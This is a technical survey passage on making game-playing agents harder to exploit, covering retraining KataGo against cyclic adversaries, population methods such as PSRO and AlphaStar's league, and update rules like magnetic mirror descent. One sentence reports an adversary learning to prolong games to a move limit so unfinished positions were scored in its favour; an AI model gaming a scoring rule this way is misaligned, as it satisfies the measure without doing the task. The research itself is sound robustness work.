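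Another result supports this explanation. Tseng and colleagues had trained a cyclic adversary against the December 2023 KataGo network, and they tested the agents against it. The agents, which had not seen this version in practice, improved against it during the first four rounds and then levelled off.

Agent 9 had encountered many cyclic attacks but had still overfitted to those particular ones. The share of games was also not obviously too small, since it was more than 200 times the 0.08% that KataGo's training began with.

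### Why the test needs a held-out adversary

An adversary used in training is a poor test of the finished agent. During the last round, agent 9 won about 97% of its training games against adversary 8, but at 512 visits it lost most of its games to both held-out adversaries. A developer who saw only the first result would have thought the defence had almost succeeded.

Even an adversary trained against the finished agent can make that agent look more robust than it is. Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did badly against the agents they had trained against when those agents used 16 or more visits, so agents 5, 6 and 8 looked robust. Adversary 9 later beat all three agents, even at high visits, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training.

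Adversaries that start elsewhere are a useful check on this, but they can get stuck too. The two held-out adversaries won 4% and 5% of their games at 4,096 visits, while adversary 9 won 59%. Testing with the held-out adversaries alone would have made agent 9 look safe at that level of search. It therefore makes sense to include a continuation of the training adversary among the test adversaries.

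A plateau in an adversary's learning curve is not strong evidence of safety either. Both held-out adversaries had nearly stopped improving, but Wang's original adversary also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues could not predict whether more training would have produced a similar jump.

An adversary is no longer held out once the agent has trained on its games. After Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the gift adversary's losses to KataGo showed only that this fix had worked. Tseng and colleagues needed a new adversary to test whether the network had become more robust in general.

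### Finding the attacks took most of the computing power

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days spent training the agents. This is mainly because the adversaries trained for 14 times as many steps (3,587 million, compared with 256 million for the agents). Each adversary step also took about 1.3 times as much compute as an agent step.

In round 3, the agent needed 10 GPU-days of training and the adversary needed 273. This difference makes sense because once an adversary has a working attack, the agent gets a steady supply of games that show what it is doing wrong. The adversary then has to find a new attack that works against an agent that has just learned to stop its previous one.

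Problems in attack training also wasted time. In round 4, the adversary faced too big a jump in difficulty and won only 3% of its games. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a gentler curriculum would have saved 420 GPU-days. In a separate run, the future gift adversary learned to prolong its games until they hit a limit of 900 moves, perhaps because the program then scored the unfinished position in the adversary's favour. This happened in 59% of its games before Tseng and colleagues began counting such games as losses.

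Because compute was limited, adversaries in later rounds trained against agents that used less search. In the first two rounds, these agents used up to 1,024 visits. In rounds 5 to 8, the maximum was between 16 and 64, and some of the resulting attacks were weak. Tseng and colleagues were not sure that practising against such weak adversaries taught the agent anything useful.

More rounds might still work, but at the average compute used for these nine, the attacks for 100 rounds would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than twice as much as training the original KataGo network. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to produce many different attacks with less compute.

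### Would a different network help?

If KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness, changing the design might help more than retraining. For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches and can compare any two of them in a single layer.

They trained this agent from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that its rating at 65,536 visits is slightly above that of the best human player in history. It also won two of three games against professionals.

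The original cyclic adversary, which had not trained against this agent, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The attack's total compute was 467% of the agent's, mostly because the agent's own training was so short. The fine-tuning alone took 73% of the agent's compute.

Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in a similar way for comparison, and it was also highly vulnerable to the fine-tuned adversary, so the attack did not depend on the transformer design. Both agents became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary as they got stronger in normal play, although the transformer was slightly less vulnerable than a convolutional network of equal strength.

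Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board that Black should win. With 512 visits, the transformer agent gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. A board this small shouldn't require much long-range reasoning, so a somewhat deeper transformer probably wouldn't solve the problem.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. Its network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. The researchers trained ResTNet and a purely convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.44% of its games against the convolutional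 network and 23.91% against ResTNet.

This is a large improvement, but only against a fixed adversary. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, so the 23.91% isn't comparable to the results of Tseng's fresh attacks. KataGo's May 2023 network also did well against the original adversary and then lost nearly half its games to a fine-tuned one.

ResTNet also seems to have only partly learned to evaluate rings. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would own the stones at the end of the game, with 1 meaning Black and −1 meaning White. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Always answering 0, meaning "undecided", would give an error of about 1, so ResTNet was on average no more accurate than that, though still much better than a network that confidently predicts the wrong owner.

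The first version of *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) suggests, without testing it, that training by self-play could reduce the attack's success further. There is some reason for doubt, since the vision transformer became more vulnerable during self-play. But the two designs differ, so that result might not carry over.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that only plays its equal has little reason to explore unusual positions. But Ju's convolutional network learned only from human games and still lost most of its games from the ring openings, so self-play can't be the only cause. David Wu points out that such rings are rare in self-play. They may be rare in human games too, but rarity doesn't explain why agent 9 struggled after so many games with rings.

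### Is retraining worth it?

Retraining effectively blocks a known attack and takes little compute. Each defence in the nine rounds took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, compared with 21,681 for the original KataGo network. Adding hand-made positions to the training also helped KataGo with the Flying Dagger, a difficult opening sequence that early versions misplayed. This may have worked better than it did against rings because an opening sequence has far fewer variations.

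Retraining also seems to make new attacks harder to find when the agent searches deeply. Against the original KataGo network at 4,096 visits, Wang's adversary won 97% of games after training with 10% as much compute as KataGo. Against agent 9 at the same number of visits, adversaries trained with 5% and 9% as much won almost no games, and one trained with 26% won 59%. Retraining brought no such gain at low visits. The first held-out adversary was winning over 60% of games against agent 9 at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the original network.

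The human tests support the same conclusion. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, also tried the new attacks without computer help. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that he failed more than 20 times before one of the cyclic attacks beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. But the bigger ring worked on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the earlier difficulty was due more to that one attack than to the network.

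Adversary 9's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits gives no useful bound on exploitability, because an adversary that plays both colours has to win more than half its games to give one. Its 59% at 4,096 visits does give a bound, but a weaker one than an ordinary opponent gives, since the original KataGo network wins 66% of its games against agent 9 when both use 4,096 visits. That 66% also shows that retraining had made the agent somewhat worse at normal Go.

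The 42% still matters for the first of Tseng's standards because Agent 9 loses these games by letting the adversary capture a ring that an amateur could easily save. None of the defended agents was human-robust, and with extra search, none improved as quickly against its strongest adversary as against a fixed copy of itself.

Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the agent while attackers are still learning to beat it, so that they would no longer be training against a fixed opponent. But Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. An agent that keeps learning would need another way to guard against those faults.

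## Does a population of opponents make the agent harder to exploit?

Training against a population of stored opponents can stop an agent from cycling through the same strategies, and it seems to make the agent somewhat harder to exploit. But few researchers have tested this with newly trained adversaries, and the gains they found required a lot of computing power.

All of these methods try to keep old weaknesses costly. Suppose the training program has saved opponents $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ and plays a share $\sigma_j$ of the agent's games against $\mu_j$. The agent then learns to maximize

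$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\, V(\pi,\mu_j).$$

In plain alternating training, the agent plays only the latest adversary, so its reward doesn't fall if it becomes weak against an adversary from three rounds ago. If that older adversary stays in the mixture of opponents, the same weakness continues to lower the agent's reward.

The methods differ mainly in the share they give each opponent. Zhang and colleagues use this to fit most kinds of self-play into one framework, where each row of a table lists one policy's shares across its possible opponents.

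### Practising against old copies

The simplest rule is to pick old opponents at random. Bansal and colleagues used it in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) to train the simulated robots that later lost to Gleave's adversaries. They chose it because when their four-legged robots trained only against the latest opponent, one robot got ahead early and the other never recovered. Training against random old versions was more stable and produced more robust policies.

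OpenAI Five, a program that beat professional players at the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The developers included past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against most opponents because a few strategies are enough to beat its immediate predecessor. Each past version had a quality score $q$ and was chosen with probability proportional to $e^q$, so a version that scored one point lower than another was chosen about 37% as often.

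Training against older versions of its opponent prepares an agent only for behaviour those versions have shown. Bansal's runner faced randomly chosen older blockers throughout its training, but it still fell over when Gleave's adversary lay on the ground.

### Fictitious play

In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player finds the best response in each round to an equally weighted average of the opponent's past policies. In rock-paper-scissors, both players can use the same pool of policies, and a pool that starts with rock develops as follows.

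| Policies in the pool | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the mixture | Next best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Paper |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | Scissors (tied with paper) |
| 6 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | Rock (tied with scissors) |
| 12 | 4/12 | 5/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | Scissors (tied with paper) |

If we always break ties between best responses by choosing the move that was not added in the previous round, the mixture's exploitability after $n$ policies is exactly $1/n$. The newest policy still cycles through rock, paper and scissors, and only the mixture approaches the equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

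Storing every old network to play this mixture takes more and more memory. Heinrich and Silver's *neural fictitious self-play* (2016) instead trains two networks for each player. One learns a best response by Q-learning. The other learns to imitate the actions the first has chosen throughout training, so it approximates the average policy in a single network. Since both networks only approximate what the theory requires, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

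### Double oracle

Fictitious play keeps using early, weak policies as opponents. *Double oracle*, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, instead calculates what share of games each policy gets. An "oracle" is a procedure that returns a best response, and each player has one.

1. Give each player a population containing a single policy.
2. Fill in a table with the result of every policy in one population against every policy in the other.
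3. Treat this table as a small game in which players may pick only stored policies, and find its Nash equilibrium. This gives a mixture for each player.
4. For each player, find a best response to the opponent's mixture among all the policies in the full game.
5. If either player has a new best response, add it to that player's population and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In rock-paper-scissors, both players start with rock and develop in the same way.

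| Round | Population | Equilibrium of the small game | Its exploitability | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each move 1/3 | 0 | None |

So far, double oracle has added the same policies that a best-response cycle would produce. Plain alternation would now respond to scissors with rock and repeat the cycle. Double oracle still has rock and paper in the population, and the only equilibrium of the game with all three moves is to play each equally often. Every move averages 0 against that mixture, so the algorithm stops.

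When double oracle stops, neither player can do better by switching to any other policy, so the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. It always stops if the game has finitely many deterministic policies and the equilibria and best responses are exact, but in the worst case it has to add every deterministic policy first. If each player in Leduc poker makes decisions in half of the game's 936 situations, with at least two actions in each, then each player has more than $10^{140}$ deterministic policies. McAleer and colleagues note that double oracle stops early in many games, though nobody has worked out which ones.

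### Learning the best responses

Exact best responses are infeasible to compute in large games, so Lanctot and colleagues replaced them with learned ones in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their method, *Policy-Space Response Oracles* (PSRO), starts with a policy that acts at random. In each round, it uses reinforcement learning to train a new network against opponents drawn from the current mixture of policies, then simulates games to fill in the payoff table.

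PSRO doesn't specify how to choose the mixture. It approximates double oracle when the mixture is the Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, but putting all the weight on the newest policy reduces it to alternating best responses, which can cycle.

Learned best responses weaken the guarantee. Suppose every learned response comes within $\varepsilon$ of the exact one, the agent's mixture is $\sigma$, and the small game has value $u$. If the new adversary $\hat\mu$ does no better than the stored ones, then

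$$\min_\mu V(\sigma,\mu) \;\ge\; V(\sigma,\hat\mu) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; u - \varepsilon.$$

By the same argument for the other player, no policy gets more than $u + \varepsilon$ against the adversary's mixture, so NashConv is at most $2\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ is unknown in large games. If the new adversary finds no improvement, the mixture may be hard to exploit, or training may have failed to find a better adversary.

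Filling in the table also takes more games as the population grows. In Leduc poker, McAleer and colleagues trained each best response for 100,000 games and played 3,000 games for each entry in the table. When each player already has 20 policies, adding one more to each side creates 41 new pairs, which take 123,000 games. From the 34th policy onwards, filling in the new entries takes more games than training the two new best responses. McAleer and colleagues don't include the games played for the table in PSRO's training total.

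### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

PSRO evaluates a mixture only against stored opponents, so adding a new policy can make the mixture easier to exploit. McAleer and colleagues show this in a game with three moves, here called A, B and C. B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A draws with C. Both players start with A. The table gives each player's exploitability, which is half the figure McAleer and colleagues report because they add both players' figures together.

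| Round | Double oracle plays | Exploitability | Anytime double oracle plays | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 2 | A with probability 2/3, B with 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | C | 0 | C | 0 |

In round 2, double oracle has only A and B to choose from. B is the better of the two, so double oracle switches entirely to B, which loses heavily to C. This matters because researchers usually have to stop PSRO long before it converges, and they may stop after a round that raised exploitability. In a nine-move version of the game, double oracle's exploitability rises in every round except the last.

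*Anytime double oracle* limits only one player at a time to stored policies and lets the opponent use any policy in the full game. The limited player picks the mixture with the best worst-case result. If it plays A with probability $p$, an opponent playing B wins $p$ on average and one playing C wins $2(1-p)$. The player's worst-case loss is the larger of these, which is smallest at $p = 2/3$. Adding a policy only gives the player more mixtures to choose from, so its exploitability cannot rise.

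At $p = 2/3$, B and C are equally good responses, but B is already in the population. If the algorithm picked B again, its exploitability would stay at 2/3 forever. The proof of convergence therefore requires the algorithm to choose a new best response whenever one exists. McAleer and colleagues warn that a learned version may struggle to find a new best response.

Choosing the mixture in this way would require a new best response after every small change. *Anytime PSRO* instead trains a single adversary continuously. After every ten of its updates, the algorithm gives more weight to the stored policies that have been doing well against it, using the rule

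$$\sigma_i \;\propto\; \exp(0.1 \times \text{total payoff of policy } i \text{ so far}).$$

The mixture moves away from whatever the adversary is exploiting, and the adversary adapts, then joins the population at the end of the round. The guarantee that exploitability never rises no longer holds, because the adversary may be far from a best response.

McAleer and colleagues compared PSRO with Anytime PSRO in several games. In one with continuous actions, PSRO's exploitability rose so often that it took about 5 million episodes to return to the level of its random starting policy, while Anytime PSRO stayed below that level throughout. Anytime PSRO also did better in the card game Goofspiel. In Leduc poker with neural networks, the two methods did about equally well, though Anytime PSRO's curve was much smoother. With tables instead of networks, Anytime PSRO beat PSRO in Leduc, but both ended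 up far more exploitable than equilibrium-finding algorithms such as CFR do in this game.

### AlphaStar's league

The largest experiment with a population is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies and can see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes a "league" in which some agents try to beat everyone and others only look for weaknesses. DeepMind (2019) compares this to a player who asks friends to practise particular strategies with them, where the friends try to expose the player's flaws rather than beat every possible opponent.

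The league had 12 learning agents, four for each of the game's three races. All started from networks trained to imitate human players.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% all past players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents they can no longer beat | Current main agents, or older versions if they rarely win | All past players |
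| A frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every league player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the starting network | Never | After each copy | 25% chance after each copy |

The resets make the exploiters look for new weaknesses instead of refining one attack. By the end, the league contained almost 900 frozen players.

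Drawing past players with equal probability would waste games on opponents that the agent always beats. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that an opponent can also be too strong to learn from. AlphaStar therefore used *prioritized fictitious self-play*. If the agent beats opponent $j$ with probability $x_j$, the program chooses that opponent with probability

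$$\sigma_j = \frac{(1-x_j)^p}{\sum_i (1-x_i)^p}.$$

Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against nine old opponents and 10% against a tenth. The tenth gets 10% of the games with equal shares, 50% with $p = 1$, and 90% with $p = 2$. An agent can raise its average result while ignoring one rare opponent that always beats it, but a high $p$ gives that opponent a larger share of the games, which brings the training goal closer to the worst case. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the program used the weight $x_j(1-x_j)$ instead, which favors opponents of about the same strength.

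### What the league added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this design in shorter runs on one map with one race. They first compared ways of choosing opponents for the main agent. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
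| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

With plain self-play, the agent learned quickly but forgot how to beat earlier versions of itself. Training only against past versions reduced forgetting but left the agent much weaker after the same amount of training. With a mixture of self-play and past versions, the agent learned quickly and forgot less.

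They then added exploiters. "Population performance" here is the result a league gets when it plays another league and both use their best mixtures.

| League | Elo rating of the main agent | Population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters clearly helped, but these figures may overstate how much. The second measure scores the whole league, so it counts the exploiters' own play as well as their effect on the main agent. The opponents used for the Elo ratings also included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, and these may have resembled the opponents some of these agents had trained against.

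In the full run, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and the equilibrium of the league put most of its weight on recent players. Both results suggest that the main agents were improving rather than cycling. They also improved over training against 17 separately trained strategies, though those strategies imitated human play and were not trained to beat AlphaStar.

A main exploiter is close to a fresh adversary, because it restarts from the imitation network and attacks the current main agents. However, its budget of 4 billion steps was small. At AlphaStar's speed of about 50,000 steps a second, that takes 22 hours, or 2% of the 44 days that the main agents trained. Agents in the league were also penalized for departing from human play, which makes a bizarre winning strategy like the cyclic attack on KataGo harder to discover.

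AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players online. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this evaluation does not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play.

### Fresh adversaries against trained populations

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, ran the more direct test. They trained an agent against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random seeds, alternating between training the opponents and training the agent. Each opponent trained for as many timesteps as the agent, so the total was $n+1$ times the agent's own timesteps. They then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it. In most experiments they trained five agents and attacked each with three adversaries.

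One of the two games was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million timesteps lost on average to adversaries that had trained for less than 15 million, though some of the agents resisted. Adversaries needed longer to beat agents trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents. With 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as long as against the self-play agents, but each further increase in population size helped less.

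Training with 80 opponents takes about 2 billion timesteps in total, and the attack takes almost 30 million, or about 1.5% of that number. Against self-play, the figure was 60%. Training with a population increased the number of timesteps the attack needed, but increased the defender's training by a larger factor.

When the adversaries trained for longer, those attacking the population-trained agents kept improving and eventually beat them on average, while those attacking self-play agents got worse after about 20 million timesteps. By the end, the self-play agents unexpectedly looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training was unstable against self-play agents. Such instability would give those agents little protection, because an attacker can save the adversary when it performs best.

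Their other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. Only one player knows which is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. An adversary that knew the target earned almost twice as much reward against the self-play agent as that agent's usual opponent did. The attack failed when the players couldn't send messages.

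When the agent trained against two opponents in Simple Push, an adversary that trained as long as the agent got only roughly normal results. Adversaries that trained twice as long gained a modest advantage. Training against 4, 8 or 16 opponents protected the agent no better than training against two. Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, many fewer than Laser Tag, so a little variety may be enough to teach the agent to ignore the messages.

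Czempin and Gleave argue that the extra training is often acceptable, because a developer can limit how many games outsiders play against the agent and more self-play usually does not help once an agent has stopped improving. They tested only one kind of attack in two small games, so their results are weak evidence of how many opponents an agent would need in Go.

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky and colleagues trained an agent against several adversaries instead of one. As in RARL, the adversaries disturbed the movement of a controlled system. The agent overfitted less to particular adversaries and did better on held-out test conditions than an agent trained against a single adversary. It was also less brittle than an agent trained with randomly varied physics.

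Vinitsky and colleagues found that the benefit of adding adversaries levelled off at fairly small populations. Czempin and Gleave suggest that there may be fewer different ways to disturb a robot than to play against it. The adversaries in Vinitsky's experiment also shared one training budget, so each trained less as the population grew. The team tested its agents against adversaries from other training runs, which is an easier test than a new attack aimed at the finished agent.

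### Getting opponents that really differ

In rock-paper-scissors, ten opponents that all play paper teach an agent no more than one does. Starting from different random seeds can lead to different strategies, but the training doesn't reward opponents for differing. The Go adversaries that agent 9 practised against also lacked variety, since nearly all of them captured rings of stones.

AlphaStar got much of its variety from human games. In the short runs, agents that learned without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, and those that only started from the imitation network reached 1,020. Adding the penalty for departing from human play raised the rating to 1,400, and adding rewards for following build orders sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. The penalty and the rewards together added 520 points, compared with 284 for the exploiters. Many games have no comparable collection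 of human play, and a population that stays close to human strategies leaves other strategies unexplored.

A league also needs a lot of computing power. Each of AlphaStar's 12 agents used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, and nine of the 12 were exploiters, so three quarters of the computing power went into looking for weaknesses. *TStarBot-X* (2020) used a similar league of five agents for one StarCraft race, generating games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learning from them at 1/30. Its agents kept getting stronger, but within five days the league had little strategic variety.

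Later work has tried to make the exploiters more efficient. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposes an exploiter that learns from less data. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a specific goal and reports that these exploiters are much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. Giving exploiters different goals forces them to learn different strategies, which changing the random seed does not, but someone has to choose goals that lead to useful attacks.

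*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) adds variety by having a language model write policies as computer programs instead of training networks step by step, which lets it jump from one strategy to a completely different one. In the most successful version, the model receives two competing programs, the result of their match and some similar programs, and has to write something new. A second network then turns the new program into a list of 64 numbers so that the system can find its nearest neighbours in the archive. If the language model classifies the program as new, the archive keeps it. Otherwise the program competes with its nearest neighbour, and the better one stays.

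One system built an archive of programs for playing Car Tag, a game in which one player chases another. The archive included heuristics, tree search and programs that learn during play, and the best policies beat strong human-designed ones. A simpler version that kept only one program per player also beat the human designs, so the archive wasn't necessary for that. The system measures how different programs are by comparing their text, so two programs that play alike can count as different. Beating human designs is also an easier test than facing an adversary trained against the finished policy.

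*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the number of games PSRO needs, while *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can read. By reading these policies, a researcher could check whether two opponents in a population use different strategies or the same one written in two ways.

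## Can a different update rule make the agent harder to exploit?

Changing the update rule can stop two learners from cycling, without the need to store old opponents. In games small enough to compute exploitability exactly, some of these rules also produce agents that are harder to exploit than those trained against populations. Most of the proofs apply to policies stored as tables, so the evidence for using these rules with neural networks comes from experiments.

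A different update rule has to stop the players from spiralling away from the equilibrium in matching pennies, where the agent changes $x$ to raise $xy$ and the adversary changes $y$ to lower it. As the section on cycling showed, simultaneous steps of size $h = 0.1$ multiply the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01 each time.

### Looking one step ahead

The players spiral because each responds to the opponent's current position, and the opponent is about to move. The *extragradient* method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, first takes a trial step to see where both players are heading:

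$$\tilde x = x + hy, \qquad \tilde y = y - hx.$$

Both players then return to where they were and take the real step using the gradients at the trial point:

$$x' = x + h\tilde y = (1-h^2)x + hy, \qquad y' = y - h\tilde x = (1-h^2)y - hx.$$

Each step of this update multiplies the players' squared distance from the equilibrium by $(1-h^2)^2 + h^2$, which is about 0.990 for $h = 0.1$. The players now spiral inwards and halve their distance about every 140 steps.

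An *optimistic* update replaces the trial step with a forecast. It assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it has just changed:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 2hy_t - hy_{t-1}, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 2hx_t + hx_{t-1}.$$

In this game, the squared distance also eventually shrinks by about 1% a step. The optimistic update needs only one new gradient per step, while extragradient needs two. In reinforcement learning, every gradient estimate requires a batch of games, so extragradient needs roughly twice as many games per step.

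*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) cites a 2020 proof by Golowich and colleagues that the latest extragradient policy converges, not just the average of the policies over training. The proof assumes a smooth payoff that is concave in the agent's parameters and convex in the adversary's, which neural networks generally don't produce. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that extragradient's look-ahead step doesn't help in the game $\theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$, where ordinary gradient play can stall away from the equilibrium. With very small steps, extragradient follows the same path and stalls at the same points.

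### Adding a penalty

Another way to damp the cycle is to penalise both players for moving away from a reference point. With a penalty of strength 0.2 on each player and the reference at zero, the payoff $xy$ becomes

$$xy - \tfrac{0.2}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{0.2}{2}y^2.$$

The signs differ because the adversary wants the payoff to be low. Simultaneous steps of size 0.1 now give

$$x' = 0.98x + 0.1y, \qquad y' = 0.98y - 0.1x,$$

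$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (0.98^2 + 0.1^2)(x^2+y^2) \approx 0.97\,(x^2+y^2).$$

The distance halves about every 46 steps. But if the penalty is too weak for the step size, the players drift outwards again. For example, with a penalty strength of 0.05 and the same step size of 0.1, the factor is slightly above 1.

In this example, the reference point happens to be the equilibrium. Usually it isn't, and the penalty then shifts where the players settle. For example, the payoff $(x-0.5)(y-0.5)$ has its equilibrium at $x = y = 0.5$, but with the same penalty, the players settle at about $x = 0.38$ and $y = 0.58$, where the agent's exploitability is about 0.06.

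Weakening the penalty reduces this error. Halving its strength from 0.2 to 0.1 roughly halves the distance between the point where the players settle and the true equilibrium, but this may also require smaller update steps.

The other remedy is to keep the penalty at the same strength and move the reference point to wherever the players have just settled. If they then settle at the reference point again, the penalty has no effect there, so they must be at an equilibrium of the original game. In the example, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about five each time the reference point moves, from 0.71 to 0.14, 0.027 and 0.005.

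### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, apply this idea to policies. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, calls the reference policy a "magnet" and measures distance by KL divergence. Let $q_t(a)$ be the expected return of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. The update is

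$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q_t(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

The first term rewards good actions, the second pulls the policy towards the magnet $\rho$, and the third limits how far it moves in one update. When there are finitely many actions, the solution is

$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \;\propto\; \big[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

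The rock-paper-scissors agent from the first section plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it plays a copy of itself, with $\alpha = \eta = 0.2$ and a magnet that plays each move equally often, one update changes these probabilities to 0.484, 0.320 and 0.197. Paper becomes more likely because it wins more often than it loses against the copy. Scissors becomes slightly less likely because it loses more often than it wins, but without the magnet its probability would have fallen further, to 0.192.

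A magnet that gives every action the same probability acts as a bonus for randomness. The players then converge to a quantal response equilibrium, as in QARL.

Sokota and colleagues prove that the latest policies approach this equilibrium exponentially fast in one-shot games, if both players update simultaneously with exact values of $q_t$ and a small enough step size $\eta$. When all payoffs are between −1 and 1, $\eta \le \alpha$ is small enough. The proof extends to games with several moves and hidden information, but only if the method stores probabilities for whole sequences of a player's actions. Reinforcement learning instead updates the probabilities at each decision separately. They have no proof for that version, but it also converged in their experiments with small games.

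Shrinking $\alpha$ and letting the magnet trail behind the current policy are both meant to move the result from the quantal response equilibrium to a true one. In small games with exact values, both versions did about as well as *counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) or better. CFR is a standard equilibrium-finding method that adjusts the policy in each situation according to how much better the other actions would have done. Its improved version, CFR+, did best. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), magnetic mirror descent still has no known convergence proof when the magnet moves or the penalty shrinks.

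Sokota and colleagues also trained neural networks by self-play in two board games with hidden moves. They estimated exploitability by training an adversary for 10 million steps against each agent. Their method, magnetic mirror descent, did much better than neural fictitious self-play, and PPO did not reliably become less exploitable. However, the researchers tuned the settings for their own method and used default settings for the other two.

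### Regularised Nash dynamics in Stratego

DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, changes the rewards instead of the update rule (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). Its training method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), repeats three steps.

1. Change the rewards. When player $i$ chooses $a^i$ and the opponent chooses $a^{-i}$, player $i$ receives
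$$r^i(a^i,a^{-i}) - \eta\log\frac{\pi^i(a^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{reg}}(a^i)} + \eta\log\frac{\pi^{-i}(a^{-i})}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{reg}}(a^{-i})}.$$
A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference policy $\pi_{\text{reg}}$ does, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.
2. Train both players on the new rewards until they settle. In the theory, the probabilities follow
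$$\frac{d}{d\tau}\pi^i(a) = \pi^i(a)\Big[Q^i(a) - \sum_b \pi^i(b)\,Q^i(b)\Big],$$
so an action becomes more likely if its expected return $Q^i$ is above the player's average.
3. Use the policies they settle on as the new reference, and return to step 1.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Both reference policies show heads 99.9% of the time, and $\eta$ is 0.2. The players first settle at 89.6% and 26.3% heads. Repeating the calculation with these policies as the new references gives about 47% and 39%, and a third round gives 48% and 50%.

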